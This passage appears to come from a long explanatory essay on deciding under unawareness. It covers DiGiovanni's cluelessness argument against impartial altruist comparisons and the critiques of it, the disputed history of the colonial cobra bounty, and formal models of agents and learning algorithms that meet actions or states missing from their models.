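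The bandit can use expected value to decide whether to spare the woman. As far as he can tell, her descendants are as likely to prevent a war as to start one. Let U be the difference that all these unforeseeable effects make to the value of sparing her. If U is as likely to be u as −u, for every u, then its expected value is zero, and the foreseeable benefit to the woman gives sparing her the higher expected value. The bandit still doesn't know which act will turn out better, a predicament that Hilary Greaves called *simple cluelessness* in 2016.

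She contrasted it with *complex cluelessness*, in which a person has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would be systematically better and other reasons to think the opposite, and cannot tell how to weigh them. Nets save children, which might increase the population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the climate, and these considerations need not balance.

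Unawareness is one possible cause of complex cluelessness. The donor could think of every effect of population growth and still be unable to weigh them. She could also be unaware of many consequences without being clueless. When she picks a present for an old friend, for example, the consequences she hasn't thought of hardly matter for her purpose.

In a 2021 talk, Joe Roussos argued that unawareness is a particular problem for *longtermism*, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important. A charity evaluator that looks only at near-term benefits to a particular population can largely manage despite unawareness, but a longtermist is probably unaware of the most important effects of her actions. Roussos also pointed out that adding a catch-all outcome doesn't help until somebody explains how to value it.

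Greaves and MacAskill (2021) had thought the problem less serious in *The case for strong longtermism*. They grant that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have overlooked the value of science and tried to spread Christianity by force. But they ask which choice is reasonable given what a person knows when she acts, and they see failing to draw a distinction as much like not knowing a fact. In both cases she lacks information about the consequences and must make trade-offs anyway.

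### DiGiovanni's three premises

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues that the donor cannot make those trade-offs. DiGiovanni first published the argument as a series of essays in 2025 and has since restated it in three premises. In his terms, a person *c-prefers* act A to act B if she prefers A because of an impartial comparison of their possible consequences.

Under the normative premise, such a preference is justified only if the donor in some sense expects that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb. She needn't know what her idealised self would conclude. For example, if she had exactly as much reason to think the answer was x as −x, she could expect it to be zero. DiGiovanni admits that it is unclear exactly what this kind of "expectation" is.

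According to the conceptual premise, if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting her idealised self to rank A above, below or level with B. This premise has two parts: she shouldn't put a precise expected value on each act, and she shouldn't always force herself to compare them by a less formal best guess.

On this view, best guesses are arbitrary because an impartial altruist's values apply to detailed futures that specify how many beings exist and how each fares. If she could list such futures, she could say that A saves two more lives in one, B saves one more in another, and the second future is three times as likely. But "the region grows richer" covers an enormous number of futures, good and terrible, and the catch-all covers even more. Her values don't determine what number to give either of these, and DiGiovanni thinks her evidence doesn't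 single one out, so she would have as much reason to pick many other numbers as the one she picks.

The third premise, which he calls empirical, is that our understanding really is this coarse for any pair of actions. We know little about the mechanisms that will shape the distant future, and people who try to improve the world as a whole keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. A donor may start with human poverty, then consider that farmed animals outnumber people, wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and future beings may outnumber all of these. A child saved by a net may grow up to eat meat, so considering farmed animals could be enough to change her view of the nets.

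He concludes that "we aren't justified in c-preferring any action over any other." This does not mean that all actions are equally good, or that nothing the donor does matters. She can still have other kinds of reasons, such as honesty, compassion or loyalty. When a commenter asked in 2026 whether people would always be clueless, DiGiovanni replied that we probably are now, but that much more evidence and better models could plausibly change this for some comparisons.

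### One discovery, three estimates

The formal version of the argument is in the third essay of the series, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. It replaces a single expected value with a set, which DiGiovanni calls *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. The agent lists the possibilities she can think of and adds a catch-all. She divides each entry into more specific versions and gives every version a value. Her probabilities for the versions are imprecise and include every distribution that her evidence and principles allow. If P is the set of these distributions and v(w) is the value of version w, then

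$$UEV(A) = \Big\{ \sum_{w} p(w \mid A)\,v(w) \;:\; p \in P \Big\}$$

As with the two medicines, A is better than B only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution p in P. If A has the higher expected value under some distributions and B under others, the two are incomparable.

Much of the spread comes from not knowing how we come to think of some effects and miss others. Suppose the effects that the donor can assess make the nets worth 1 more than the cataract operations. The effects she hasn't thought of are either mostly bad, which would change the nets' relative value by −8, or mostly good, which would change it by +8. She first thinks the two equally likely. Then she learns that some families use the nets for fishing, which could empty a lake. Counting this, the nets are still ahead by 1 on the effects she knows about. How should the discovery change her view of the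 effects that remain unknown?

By Bayes's rule, that depends on how likely she was to hear of such a drawback in each case. All the numbers here are invented.

| How drawbacks come to light | Chance of hearing of one if the rest are mostly bad | Same, if the rest are mostly good | Probability that the rest are mostly bad | Value of nets minus cataracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More often when there are many | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | −3 |
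| Equally often either way | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Critics find most of them early | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 5 |

For instance, the difference in the first row is 1 + 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 8 = −3. In the last row, a known drawback is a sign that critics have searched hard and that few others are left to find.

If she can't rule out any of these accounts, the difference in value runs from −3 to +5, and neither charity is better. They aren't equal either, because if they were, any small improvement to the nets would make the nets the better choice. An improvement worth 0.5 only moves the range to −2.5 to +5.5, so she still can't compare them. The nets would need an improvement worth more than 3 to be the better choice.

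The essay gives reasons to take several such accounts seriously. People who like to intervene may think more readily of hypotheses that favour intervention, while cautious people may notice more of the dangers. What a donor hears also depends on her interests, her friends and what she happens to read. DiGiovanni claims only that the donor can't tell how these biases add up, not that they make the known effects look too good.

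The donor might reply that the limits of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni says he pulled the ranges in his own worked example out of thin air, and asks why anyone would respond by making an even more arbitrary guess. This is a fair defence of using a range, but under his rule the result depends on the limits. In the table, the nets are better as long as she can exclude every probability of "mostly bad" from 0.5625 upwards. Whether she may exclude them is also a matter of judgement, and a small disagreement about it could determine whether she has a preference at all.

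Even assumptions that seem favourable can leave the sign of an intervention's expected value unclear. In one of his examples, an intervention makes a future controlled by AI systems that have disempowered humanity 11 percentage points less likely. Ten of those points go to a future shaped by benevolent people and one to a future shaped by malevolent people. The benevolent future is worth between 70 and 75, the AI-controlled one between 40 and 65, and the malevolent one between 0 and 30. With the values least favourable to the intervention, the change is worth 0.1 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15. With the most favourable values, it is worth 3.4.

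### When ranges overlap but one option is better

Comparing the two ranges can mislead, because a distribution that gives A a low expected value may give B an even lower one. Suppose A's expected value ranges from −10 to 12 and B's from −11 to 11. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Probability distribution | A | B, moving with A | B, moving against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic about A | −10 | −11 | 11 |
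| Intermediate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic about A | 12 | 11 | −11 |

If B's expected value rises and falls with A's, then A's is 1 higher under every distribution, so A is better even though the ranges overlap almost completely. If B's expected value falls when A's rises, then A's minus B's runs from −21 to 23, and the two charities are incomparable. The ranges are the same in both cases, so the donor has to work out the difference under each distribution before she can compare the charities.

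A could stay exactly 1 ahead if both charities ran the same programme in the same villages and A's nets were also softer to the touch, with no further consequences. But differences between real charities do have further consequences. Suppose one charity delivers 1,000 nets and another, for the same money, delivers 900 of the same kind. If every effect is proportional to the number of nets, and 1,000 nets are worth between −30 and 50 compared with none, then the extra 100 are worth between −3 and 5. The donor can't prefer the more efficient charity, because she is unsure whether the nets do more good than harm.

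Many people would rather give up a premise than accept this. DiGiovanni reports that Richard Yetter Chappell and Andreas Mogensen have both objected that some acts are obviously better for the world than others, which is a good reason to reject any philosophical argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive that an act has better total consequences. That depends on how its particular consequences add up, and he argues that we shouldn't trust an intuition about such a complicated sum. His answer weakens the intuition but doesn't remove it. The premises about idealised selves and coarse understanding also rest on intuitions, and some readers will find those less secure than the judgement that 1,000 nets are better than 900.

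### Whether a best guess is still required

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays and that the judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had not significantly changed their minds. They did not award the extra prize of up to $50,000. The judges' response is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one of them wrote the argument and Clifton had worked with him on related questions.

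Several critics hold that the donor needs a precise best guess. DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares, who says that people have to turn their uncertainty into a decision when it comes time to act, and Carl Shulman, who says that coarser probabilities lead to worse decisions and predictions. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not give the donor an impartial reason to prefer either option. He also thinks the claim about worse decisions assumes what the critics need to prove, because we can score a method by its average results only after deciding how much weight to give each kind of decision problem.

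That reply is less convincing against predictions, because we can check forecasters' answers about wars and elections without assuming anything about the far future. Gregory Lewis argues from their record that our guesses about which actions are better should also do somewhat better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. But the guesses may also track other things, such as which hypotheses happened to occur to the forecaster, and he sees no clear way to weigh one against the other. The forecasters' questions also had answers within a few years, so their success is little evidence that forecasters would do well on questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

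The philosopher Adam Elga argues for precise probabilities without relying on track records. Suppose someone's probability for a hypothesis H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. She is offered a bet that loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and immediately afterwards a second bet with those payoffs reversed. The first bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and the second's from −$7.50 to $10. Each is therefore incomparable with not betting, so she is permitted to turn both down, even though taking both would have earned her $5 for certain.

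Money pumps, in which someone pays for a series of trades that brings her back to where she started, but poorer, exploit the same gap. DiGiovanni replies that these arguments assume *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what a person should do at each point depends only on the options still open, not on how she got there. An agent who rejects this principle can notice that taking both bets is better than taking neither under every probability, take the first, and then take the second because she took the first. This works when she can see the whole sequence in advance. A donor rarely knows what options she will have next year, but without that knowledge she can't be sure of winning the $5 anyway.

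Two competition entries accept imprecision but try to get more guidance out of it. Elliott Thornley's entry, listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), does so by considering third options and randomised ones. Suppose charity A is worth 10 under one admissible distribution and 0 under the other, B is worth 0 and 10 respectively, and C is worth 4 under both. No two of the three are comparable, so DiGiovanni's rule lets the donor choose C, even though another charity is better under each distribution. But tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 under both distributions, so the donor is justified in preferring the toss to C. In this case, the claim that no such preference is ever justified is false. One of the judges called this "a really neat argument" but, according to Aldred, doubted that people can identify options like C in practice. The judge added that an option that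 is best under one distribution may be terrible under another, so it shouldn't override other moral views.

Magnus Vinding proposes degrees of preference, since it seems odd that one contrary distribution should remove a preference that all the others support. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the ranges −10 to 12 and −11 to 11, that gives 1/22, or about 0.05, which is a very faint preference for A. This is clearly too weak if A is 1 higher under every distribution, yet the score would be the same if B's value fell as A's rose. A judge suggested using the midpoint of the differences instead. But that midpoint is also 1 in the case of the nets and the cataracts, where the difference runs from −3 to 5, so such a measure must also account for the spread. The judges also worried that the limits of the ranges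 are too vague for anyone to calculate even a degree of preference.

Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* describes the donor's estimate as the latest output of an unfinished calculation. West already knew the facts behind an argument about animals that surprised him, but he had never combined them. People often act on unfinished calculations. Whether the donor should depends on the remaining terms, and DiGiovanni's history of reversals is meant to show that these could easily change the estimate's sign.

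### Whether the unknown effects cancel

A donor could keep precise values without much guessing if the effects she has not thought of averaged zero. DiGiovanni quotes William MacAskill as saying that the chance of doing even more good than expected cancels out the chance of harm from remote "butterfly effects". This is also the reply to Lenman's bandit, and it works for effects when nothing we know about them distinguishes one act from another.

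DiGiovanni objects that the symmetry breaks as soon as we discover a new consideration, because the discovery is evidence about the ones we are still missing. Robi Rahman, a commenter, welcomed this, arguing that if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that discoveries point in several directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous. In the table of nets and fish, the correction is −4, 0 or +4, depending on how drawbacks are discovered.

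The fact that the symmetry broke doesn't by itself show that the donor was wrong to assume it. Before she heard about the fishing, she could have valued the unknown effects at zero while expecting some discovery to move that value up or down. Under awareness reflection, she should do so if the expected movements balance. His objection is stronger when applied to what she has already learned. She has heard of dozens of considerations about population, animals and economic growth, and she would have to believe that their implications for the considerations she hasn't heard of sum to exactly zero. If she is unsure of that, her estimate spreads out around zero, and a near-term advantage of 1 may no longer be enough.

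### Past success and simple rules

Perhaps the donor can rely on policies that have worked before. Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew nothing of the problems that would matter most in 2000. That person could still have guessed that peace, wisdom and good institutions were worth promoting, and most of us would say the guess was right.

DiGiovanni agrees that past success justifies many everyday decisions, but doubts that it does the same for a donor who counts everyone. Peace helped people over two centuries for reasons we understand, to do with trade, health and human nature. Whether it improves the whole future may depend on quite different things. Factory farming also grew in rich and stable societies, which shows how the verdict can change when we count more beings. He thinks the historical evidence still carries some weight, but too little to settle a comparison that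 other evidence leaves unresolved.

Another defence of simple rules is that longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. If each step of an argument has a 0.8 chance of being right and the steps are independent, a one-step prediction holds with probability 0.8 and a five-step prediction with probability of about 0.33. The donor might therefore concentrate on direct benefits and ignore elaborate predictions about how nets affect world politics. DiGiovanni answers that the indirect effects may still matter a lot together. If there are ten of them, each predicted in five steps, as large as the direct benefit and in the same direction, their combined expected value is about 3.3, compared with 0.8 for the direct benefit. The simple rule works if the indirect effects are few, small or roughly balanced, but the donor needs an argument for whichever of these she relies on. She usually has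 such an argument when her goal is to help a particular village this year.

### Whether the donor must compare whole futures

Everyone in these exchanges assumes that the donor's preference must rest on a view about total consequences. Critics have said there is no good reason to require this. They suggest that impartiality might only require her to give equal weight to everyone whose interests she can assess, not to compare everything that could ever happen. She would then be justified in choosing the nets because they do more for the people she can identify, without having to consult her idealised self.

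DiGiovanni answers that a rule or a local benefit doesn't explain why the act is better overall, which is what an impartial altruist claims. He seems to be right about a donor who wants to count all consequences equally. If she leaves out the distant ones because they are hard to assess, she has changed her goal. On his view, the lives the nets save are some evidence about the total, but they add 1 to a sum whose other terms run from −4 to 4. The dispute about the normative premise therefore often depends on how imprecise those other terms are. He says he feels relatively confused about this premise and would most like to see new criticism of it and of the case against best guesses.

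In his entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, James Aitchison proposes that the donor start with the considerations for and against a particular gift. She should include indirect effects when she has good evidence for them, but the bare possibility of an effect isn't a reason. DiGiovanni agrees that a bare possibility isn't enough, but he claims to have positive grounds for thinking that the missing considerations are weighty and that their balance is unclear. The donor can also have some reason to give to the net charity without having more reason to do that than anything else. Still, DiGiovanni names reasons-based choice as one of the more promising places to start.

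Clifton and others have tried to make a related idea, called *bracketing*, precise. The donor sets aside the effects she is clueless about and decides based on the rest. For the nets and the cataracts, she sets aside the range of −4 to 4, keeps the 1, and chooses the nets. DiGiovanni objects that the way we group the effects seems arbitrary. The donor could instead focus on one distant effect she can assess, such as the nets making some very good future slightly less likely by making a catastrophe slightly more likely. If she sets aside everything else, she should choose the cataracts.

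A prizewinning essay on *bottom-up bracketing* tries to remove the arbitrariness by starting with individuals. The donor asks how each person would fare under either option, ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on everyone else. The essay treats individuals as the natural units because altruistic concern is for particular people. According to Aldred, this reasoning moved one judge towards the view, but he doubted that it would guide action, because a donation to a malaria charity probably benefits some people in the far future and harms others, and we are clueless about the balance. He also thought that moments in people's lives might be better units than whole lives. If the verdict depends on which unit we use, some of the arbitrariness remains.

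### Where understanding becomes good enough

Richard Ngo points out that people are unaware of some possible consequences even in simple decisions. Nobody has a full model of what will happen if they eat a sandwich, yet people aren't clueless about whether to eat one. If unawareness makes us clueless about the charities but not about the sandwich, something must separate the two cases, and any dividing line seems arbitrary.

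DiGiovanni draws it where the comparison becomes sensitive to arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. For the sandwich, every reasonable way of filling them in gives the same answer, because we understand the mechanisms fairly well and have a long record of eating sandwiches safely. For the far future, we have neither. The line is vague, but that is a poor objection on its own, since there are clear cases on either side of many vague lines. (Robust satisficing has a similar difficulty over which scenarios to include.)

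The vagueness matters more because his conclusion covers every pair of actions, so a single justified comparison would refute it. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests looking for one by starting with an easy case, such as a button that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, and then adding uncertainties and ways the button could backfire, one at a time. If a preference for pressing the button is still justified once the case is realistic, the empirical premise is false. Buhler doesn't claim to have found such a case.

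*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that a question can be difficult without being hopeless. It takes cluelessness to imply that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgement about long-term effects, however carefully they investigated, and calls this an extremely strong claim to accept in advance. DiGiovanni's claim is narrower, since he allows that more evidence could help. But he applies the same argument to research, because research is also an action. He therefore can't recommend it by saying that it will probably improve the future, even though he thinks it might eventually answer the question.

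### Acting while clueless

A clueless donor could save the money until we know more, which would keep their options open, like a larger menu in Kreps's model. But *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, argues that whoever controls the money in 20 or 200 years may use it badly, and the extra resources would then make the damage worse. The donor can't say whether that risk outweighs the benefit of waiting.

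The donor might instead ignore the problem. If the argument is wrong, her best guess stands, and if it is right, no other choice is better, so she seems to lose nothing by giving to the net charity as planned. *A case for ignoring unawareness* calls this a very natural response but acknowledges DiGiovanni's reply that people have other reasons for acting. Suppose she promised her sister that she would support the cataract charity. If her best guess about the whole future is sound and the stakes are large, she may have to break the promise. If she has no justified view about the whole future, the promise is her best reason, and she should keep it.

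## Learning agents that meet events missing from their models

The clueless donor never finds out how her gift affected the far future. Many other agents see the results of their acts and can choose again. If a result was missing from their model, they may notice the omission and calculate expected value better next time. But an agent uses her incomplete model to choose her acts, and she sees only the results of the acts she takes.

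### A bounty on cobras and a ritual at dawn

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates the problem with two examples. In the first, the governor of a city in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, and it has not occurred to him that people might breed them. They do, some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before.

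The number of snakes can be 0, 1 or 2. The governor loses 2 for each unit of snakes and 1 for paying the bounty.

| | What the governor expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 unit of snakes, value −2 | 1 unit of snakes, value −2 |
| Bounty | no snakes, value −1 | 2 units of snakes, value −5 |

The governor is certain of his model, so he introduces the bounty. His model cannot explain the extra snakes, so he replaces it with one that includes breeding. He then withdraws the bounty.

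In the second example, a fictional tribe, the Aitions, get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual because they believe their god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. They value a day with the ritual at 9 and a day without it at 0. (These figures fit a sunrise worth 10 and a ritual that reduces the day's value by 1, in which case a day without the ritual would really be worth 10.) The sun has risen after every ritual, as they predicted, so they keep performing it.

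Neither the governor nor the tribe was interested in testing their beliefs. The governor learned from his mistake because his false model made the act that revealed it look attractive, whereas the tribe never tries the act that would reveal theirs because their false model makes it look disastrous.

### Whether anyone bred the cobras

The cobra story is better known than the evidence for it. Snakebite was certainly a serious problem. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), in 1871/72 snakes killed 1,033 people in the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, and other wild animals killed 227.

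The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traced the story of people breeding cobras for a bounty through old newspapers and official papers in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. People brought in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March. After spending £15,728 in a year, the government limited the reward to cobras and halved it. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that there was so much wild land that hunters could hardly run out of snakes. The society found no record from the time of a breeding operation, and no prosecution.

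In 1887 the Government of Bombay consulted the Bombay Natural History Society about its rewards, as the society's note *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* records. The secretary, H. M. Phipson, called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". He thought the rumour came from people who found snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office, argued that breeding would never pay because snakes take so long to mature.

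The rumour persisted despite these objections. A question in Parliament, printed in Hansard (1907), described breeding by snake charmers as an established effect of the rewards. The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001. The Juggernaut's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* gives the popular version, in which breeders in Delhi released their worthless snakes after the British cancelled the bounty, but finds little evidence for it.

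Someone may have bred snakes for money, but with no record of it there is little reason to treat the story as history. In 1877 the Government of Bombay argued against raising its rewards because this would put "a premium on breeding", so its officials had thought of the possibility beforehand. They may have overestimated its probability.

Real feedback was also harder to interpret than in the example. Recorded deaths from snakebite in Madras rose to 2,094 in 1872/73, after the bounty began. An official might have concluded that the bounty had backfired, or that clerks were counting deaths more carefully. According to the question of 1907, village registrars generally attributed unexplained deaths to snakebite.

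### Beliefs to fall back on

In the formal version of the two examples, a causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how it depends on the others. Halpern and colleagues assume that the true model stays the same while chance factors vary from one round to the next. The agent assigns probabilities to the models she has in mind, then chooses an act by its immediate expected value and by how much its result could improve her later choices.

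If at least one of the agent's models could have produced what she observes, she updates by Bayes's rule. Otherwise, she turns to a fallback belief. Formally, she has a probability assignment for every set of models, including sets to which she gave no probability, and she adopts the assignment for the set that could explain the observation. Halpern and colleagues regard the fallback as the analyst's description of how she will react, so she needn't be conscious of it beforehand.

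This shows how someone can recover from a refuted model, but the analyst has to supply the model they fall back on. In the cobra example, the governor's fallback happens to be the true model. A real governor might have decided that heavy rain had been good for snakes, and doubled the bounty. Reverse Bayesianism would not have helped him, since he believed in only one model and had just abandoned it. Halpern and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people keep a single hypothesis about what causes what and revise it by small changes. Someone who learns this way may try several wrong explanations before considering that people are breeding cobras.

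### Steady states and endless switching

An agent is in a *steady state* when her act is best given her beliefs and its results never change those beliefs. The tribe is in a steady state that rests on a false belief, and the governor is in one that rests on a true belief after he withdraws the bounty.

If chance plays no part and the true model is among those the agent could come to accept, she always reaches a steady state, because each change of mind rules out at least one of finitely many models. She then stops changing her mind, but she may stop too early, as the tribe's steady state shows.

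A little doubt could be enough to make the tribe investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they give probability q to the sun rising without them, and count each day 0.99 times as much as the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.99) = 900. If they skip one morning and the sun rises, they can sleep in from then on, which is worth 1,000 in total. If it stays dark, they lose that day and return to the ritual, which is worth 0.99 × 900 = 891. Skipping is better when

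$$1000q + 891(1-q) > 900$$

so q must be above about 0.083. A tribe with a one-in-ten doubt should therefore run the experiment. The Aitions don't because they have no doubt at all.

When chance does play a part, the agent may never settle on one action. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, presented here with levers, an agent believes that one of two levers pays off three-quarters of the time and the other half the time, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay off half the time. While she pulls the right-hand lever, each win multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 1.5, and each loss halves them. A win and a loss together reduce the odds by a quarter, so she eventually switches to the left-hand lever. The same thing happens with that lever, so she keeps switching forever.

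She never uses her fallback belief, because both of her models allow any sequence of wins and losses. Switching doesn't lower her expected winnings, since the two levers are equally good. But suppose we add a third lever that she knows pays off 60% of the time. Whatever odds she gives her two models, at least one of the original levers seems to her to pay off at least 62.5% of the time. She therefore never pulls the third lever, although it is the best.

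She could discover the error by checking her models against the whole record. If each of the original levers had won 50 of 100 pulls, the chance of so few wins from the one that supposedly pays off three-quarters of the time would be less than one in ten million. A learner should therefore be ready to abandon her models when the evidence is extremely improbable under them, even if it is not impossible.

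### Allowing for a surprise

The tribe could also suspect that their model is incomplete without having a rival model in mind. Halpern and colleagues represent this awareness of unawareness with two additional quantities. One is ξ(a), the agent's probability that act a will produce something her models can't explain. The other is v*, the value she places on her whole future if that happens. In outline, the value of an act is then

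$$V^{*}(a) = \xi(a)\,v^{*} + \big(1-\xi(a)\big)\,EV(a)$$

Here EV(a) includes both the immediate value she expects from her present models and the value of continuing afterwards. Vierø's earlier work with Karni also gave the unknown a single value, the "utility of the unknown". In the causal model, v* covers everything that follows the surprise, and some acts are more likely than others to produce a surprise.

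Suppose the Aitions think that skipping the ritual has a 0.1 chance of teaching them something they cannot now describe, and that this would make their future worth 1,000. If nothing surprising happened, they would return to the ritual for good. Skipping one morning is then worth

$$0.1 \times 1000 + 0.9 \times 891 = 901.9$$

This is slightly more than the 900 for carrying on, so they should skip. If they put v* at 950, skipping is worth 896.9, so they should carry on. The break-even value of v* is 981.

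The same formula can also lead to caution. Suppose the governor is making a one-off decision and thinks the bounty has a 0.2 chance of surprising him, compared with 0.01 for leaving things alone.

| Value of a surprise | Bounty | No bounty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.80 | −2.03 | Bounty |
| −10 | −2.80 | −2.08 | No bounty |

The break-even value is about −6.2. If he asked advisers how often official schemes had gone wrong in ways nobody expected, he might form a reasonable opinion about whether the true value was above or below that. As with new medicines, using a single value for every surprise is a weakness.

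The agent also needs a rule for changing ξ as she gains experience, which Halpern and colleagues do not specify. In a steady state, her estimates of the chance of surprise must now also stay the same. If the Aitions begin with ξ at 0.001, they will still get up before dawn every day, and nothing they experience on those mornings will give them a reason to raise it.

### Searching for actions nobody has thought of

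The governor overlooked a consequence of an act, but an agent may also overlook acts open to her. Computer scientists often study repeated choice with a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent is always in one of several states. At each step she chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on her present state and action. She looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that brings the most reward on average over time.

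Standard learning methods assume that the agent knows which actions are available. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops this assumption. For example, a first-time player of a video game may know about the arrow keys without realising that a camera also tracks her eyes. She has no reason to look for other actions unless she suspects they exist. If she does, she can choose an action called *explore*, which leaves her state unchanged but may reveal a new action for her to try.

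The results depend on D(j, t), the probability that the agent discovers a new action on her t-th attempt when all earlier attempts have failed and j actions remain to be found. If she is feeling for a button on a new phone, D rises with each failed attempt because she has less surface left to check. If she is looking for a mathematical proof, D may fall as she begins to doubt that one exists. If she tries possibilities at random, D stays constant.

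Near-optimal behaviour means that, with any required reliability short of certainty, she eventually earns almost as much as the benchmark for an agent who knew everything from the start. When D(1, t) is always below 1, Halpern and colleagues prove that she can learn to do this if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) = \infty$$

and in general cannot if the sum is finite. The reason is that the probability of still having found nothing is the product of all the chances of failure, and this product shrinks to zero only if the chances of discovery add up to infinity. The table compares three cases in which one action is missing.

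| Chance of success on attempt t | Nothing found after 10 attempts | Nothing found after 1,000 attempts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.00004 | infinite |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.091 | 0.001 | infinite |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.545 | 0.5005 | finite |

The last row is one of Halpern and colleagues' examples. After t attempts, the chance of having found nothing is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which stays above one half. So an agent may know that exactly one action is missing and what it would earn her, and still have less than an even chance of finding it, however many attempts she makes.

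They also provide an algorithm, URMAX, that works whenever the sum is infinite. It initially assigns the highest possible reward to anything the agent has not tried often enough, so she keeps trying things until she has good evidence about them. It also determines how many times she should explore in each state before assuming that nothing is left to find. With 10 states, a permitted failure rate of 0.05 and a constant discovery chance of 0.01, she should explore 669 times in each state. She doesn't need to know in advance how many states or actions there are.

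She does need to know D, and it is hard to see how she could. Over the first ten attempts in the table, the hopeless search is far more likely to succeed than the one with a constant chance of 0.01. Whether the sum is infinite depends on attempts that nobody has made yet, so records of past searches cannot settle it. An agent can reasonably assume a constant chance when she is trying combinations at random from a finite list that she understands. Halpern and colleagues' example is a computer learning to fly a helicopter, whose controls have a limited range of positions. A mathematician looking for a new method of proof has no such list. For robots with too low a chance of discovery, Halpern and colleagues recommend that human engineers design the actions instead.

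### Giving a new state the average value

An agent who knows all her actions may still arrive in a state she had never thought of. Zhu, Yang and colleagues study this problem in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They imagine a program controlling a spacecraft that has estimated the value of places on its home planet, and one of its actions takes it to a place missing from its model.

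The program learns over many episodes, each with the same number of steps. In a state that was not on its list when the episode began, it chooses the action with the highest average estimate across the states it already knows. When the episode ends, it adds the new state to its list and gives it the average of the known states' values. After that, it revises the estimate when it visits the state, as it does for any other state.

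Suppose the program values three known states at 8, 6 and 1. A new state starts at their average, 5. If the designers had divided the worst state into three smaller states, each worth 1, the new state would start at 3.4, although the world would be no different. The starting value therefore depends on how the designers divide up the part of the world the program already knows.

Zhu and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the program misses compared with an agent who follows the best policy from the first episode. With high probability, the regret after T episodes satisfies

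$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{H^3SAT} + H^4SA + H^2S\sqrt{T}\right)$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The terms that grow with T grow with its square root, so a hundred times as many episodes eventually raises the bound only about tenfold. The average regret per episode therefore approaches zero.

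The last term is added because the program starts with an incomplete list. Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as comparable with the best ones for programs that know all the states, but it matches these only when the number of actions is at least H times the number of states. Few tasks have that many actions. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the last term is about 16 times the first. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference in regret could be much smaller. The support for the method is mathematical, and the main text reports no experiments.

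The proof also relies on several assumptions:

1. After every episode, the program returns to the same starting state.
2. Every action in every state has at least some minimum chance of leading to each of the other states.
3. With high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one.
4. There are finitely many states and actions, and the program knows all the actions.

The second assumption is demanding. With 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a permitted failure rate of 0.05, the minimum chance is about 0.4 per cent, so steering left would need at least that chance of taking the spacecraft to each place in its universe. The minimum ensures that the program probably meets any given state within the first 100 episodes.

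Zhu and colleagues call their starting value "noninformative" because the program knows nothing about the new state. But the third assumption is itself substantial knowledge. It makes the average an optimistic estimate, which the algorithm relies on to keep the program exploring. If unknown states were often better than average, the program might abandon a good one too soon.

### Mistakes that end the learning

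Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the total regret over many episodes. The program gives a new state a value only after reaching it, so the value cannot help it avoid a bad state the first time. Under the assumptions, the program loses at most one episode's reward on a bad first visit, because it starts the next episode safely at home.

Suppose instead that the spacecraft has a 0.01 chance of being destroyed for good in its first episode, and that the best policy avoids this and earns 10 per episode. The expected regret from this risk alone is at least

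$$0.01 \times 10 \times (T-1)$$

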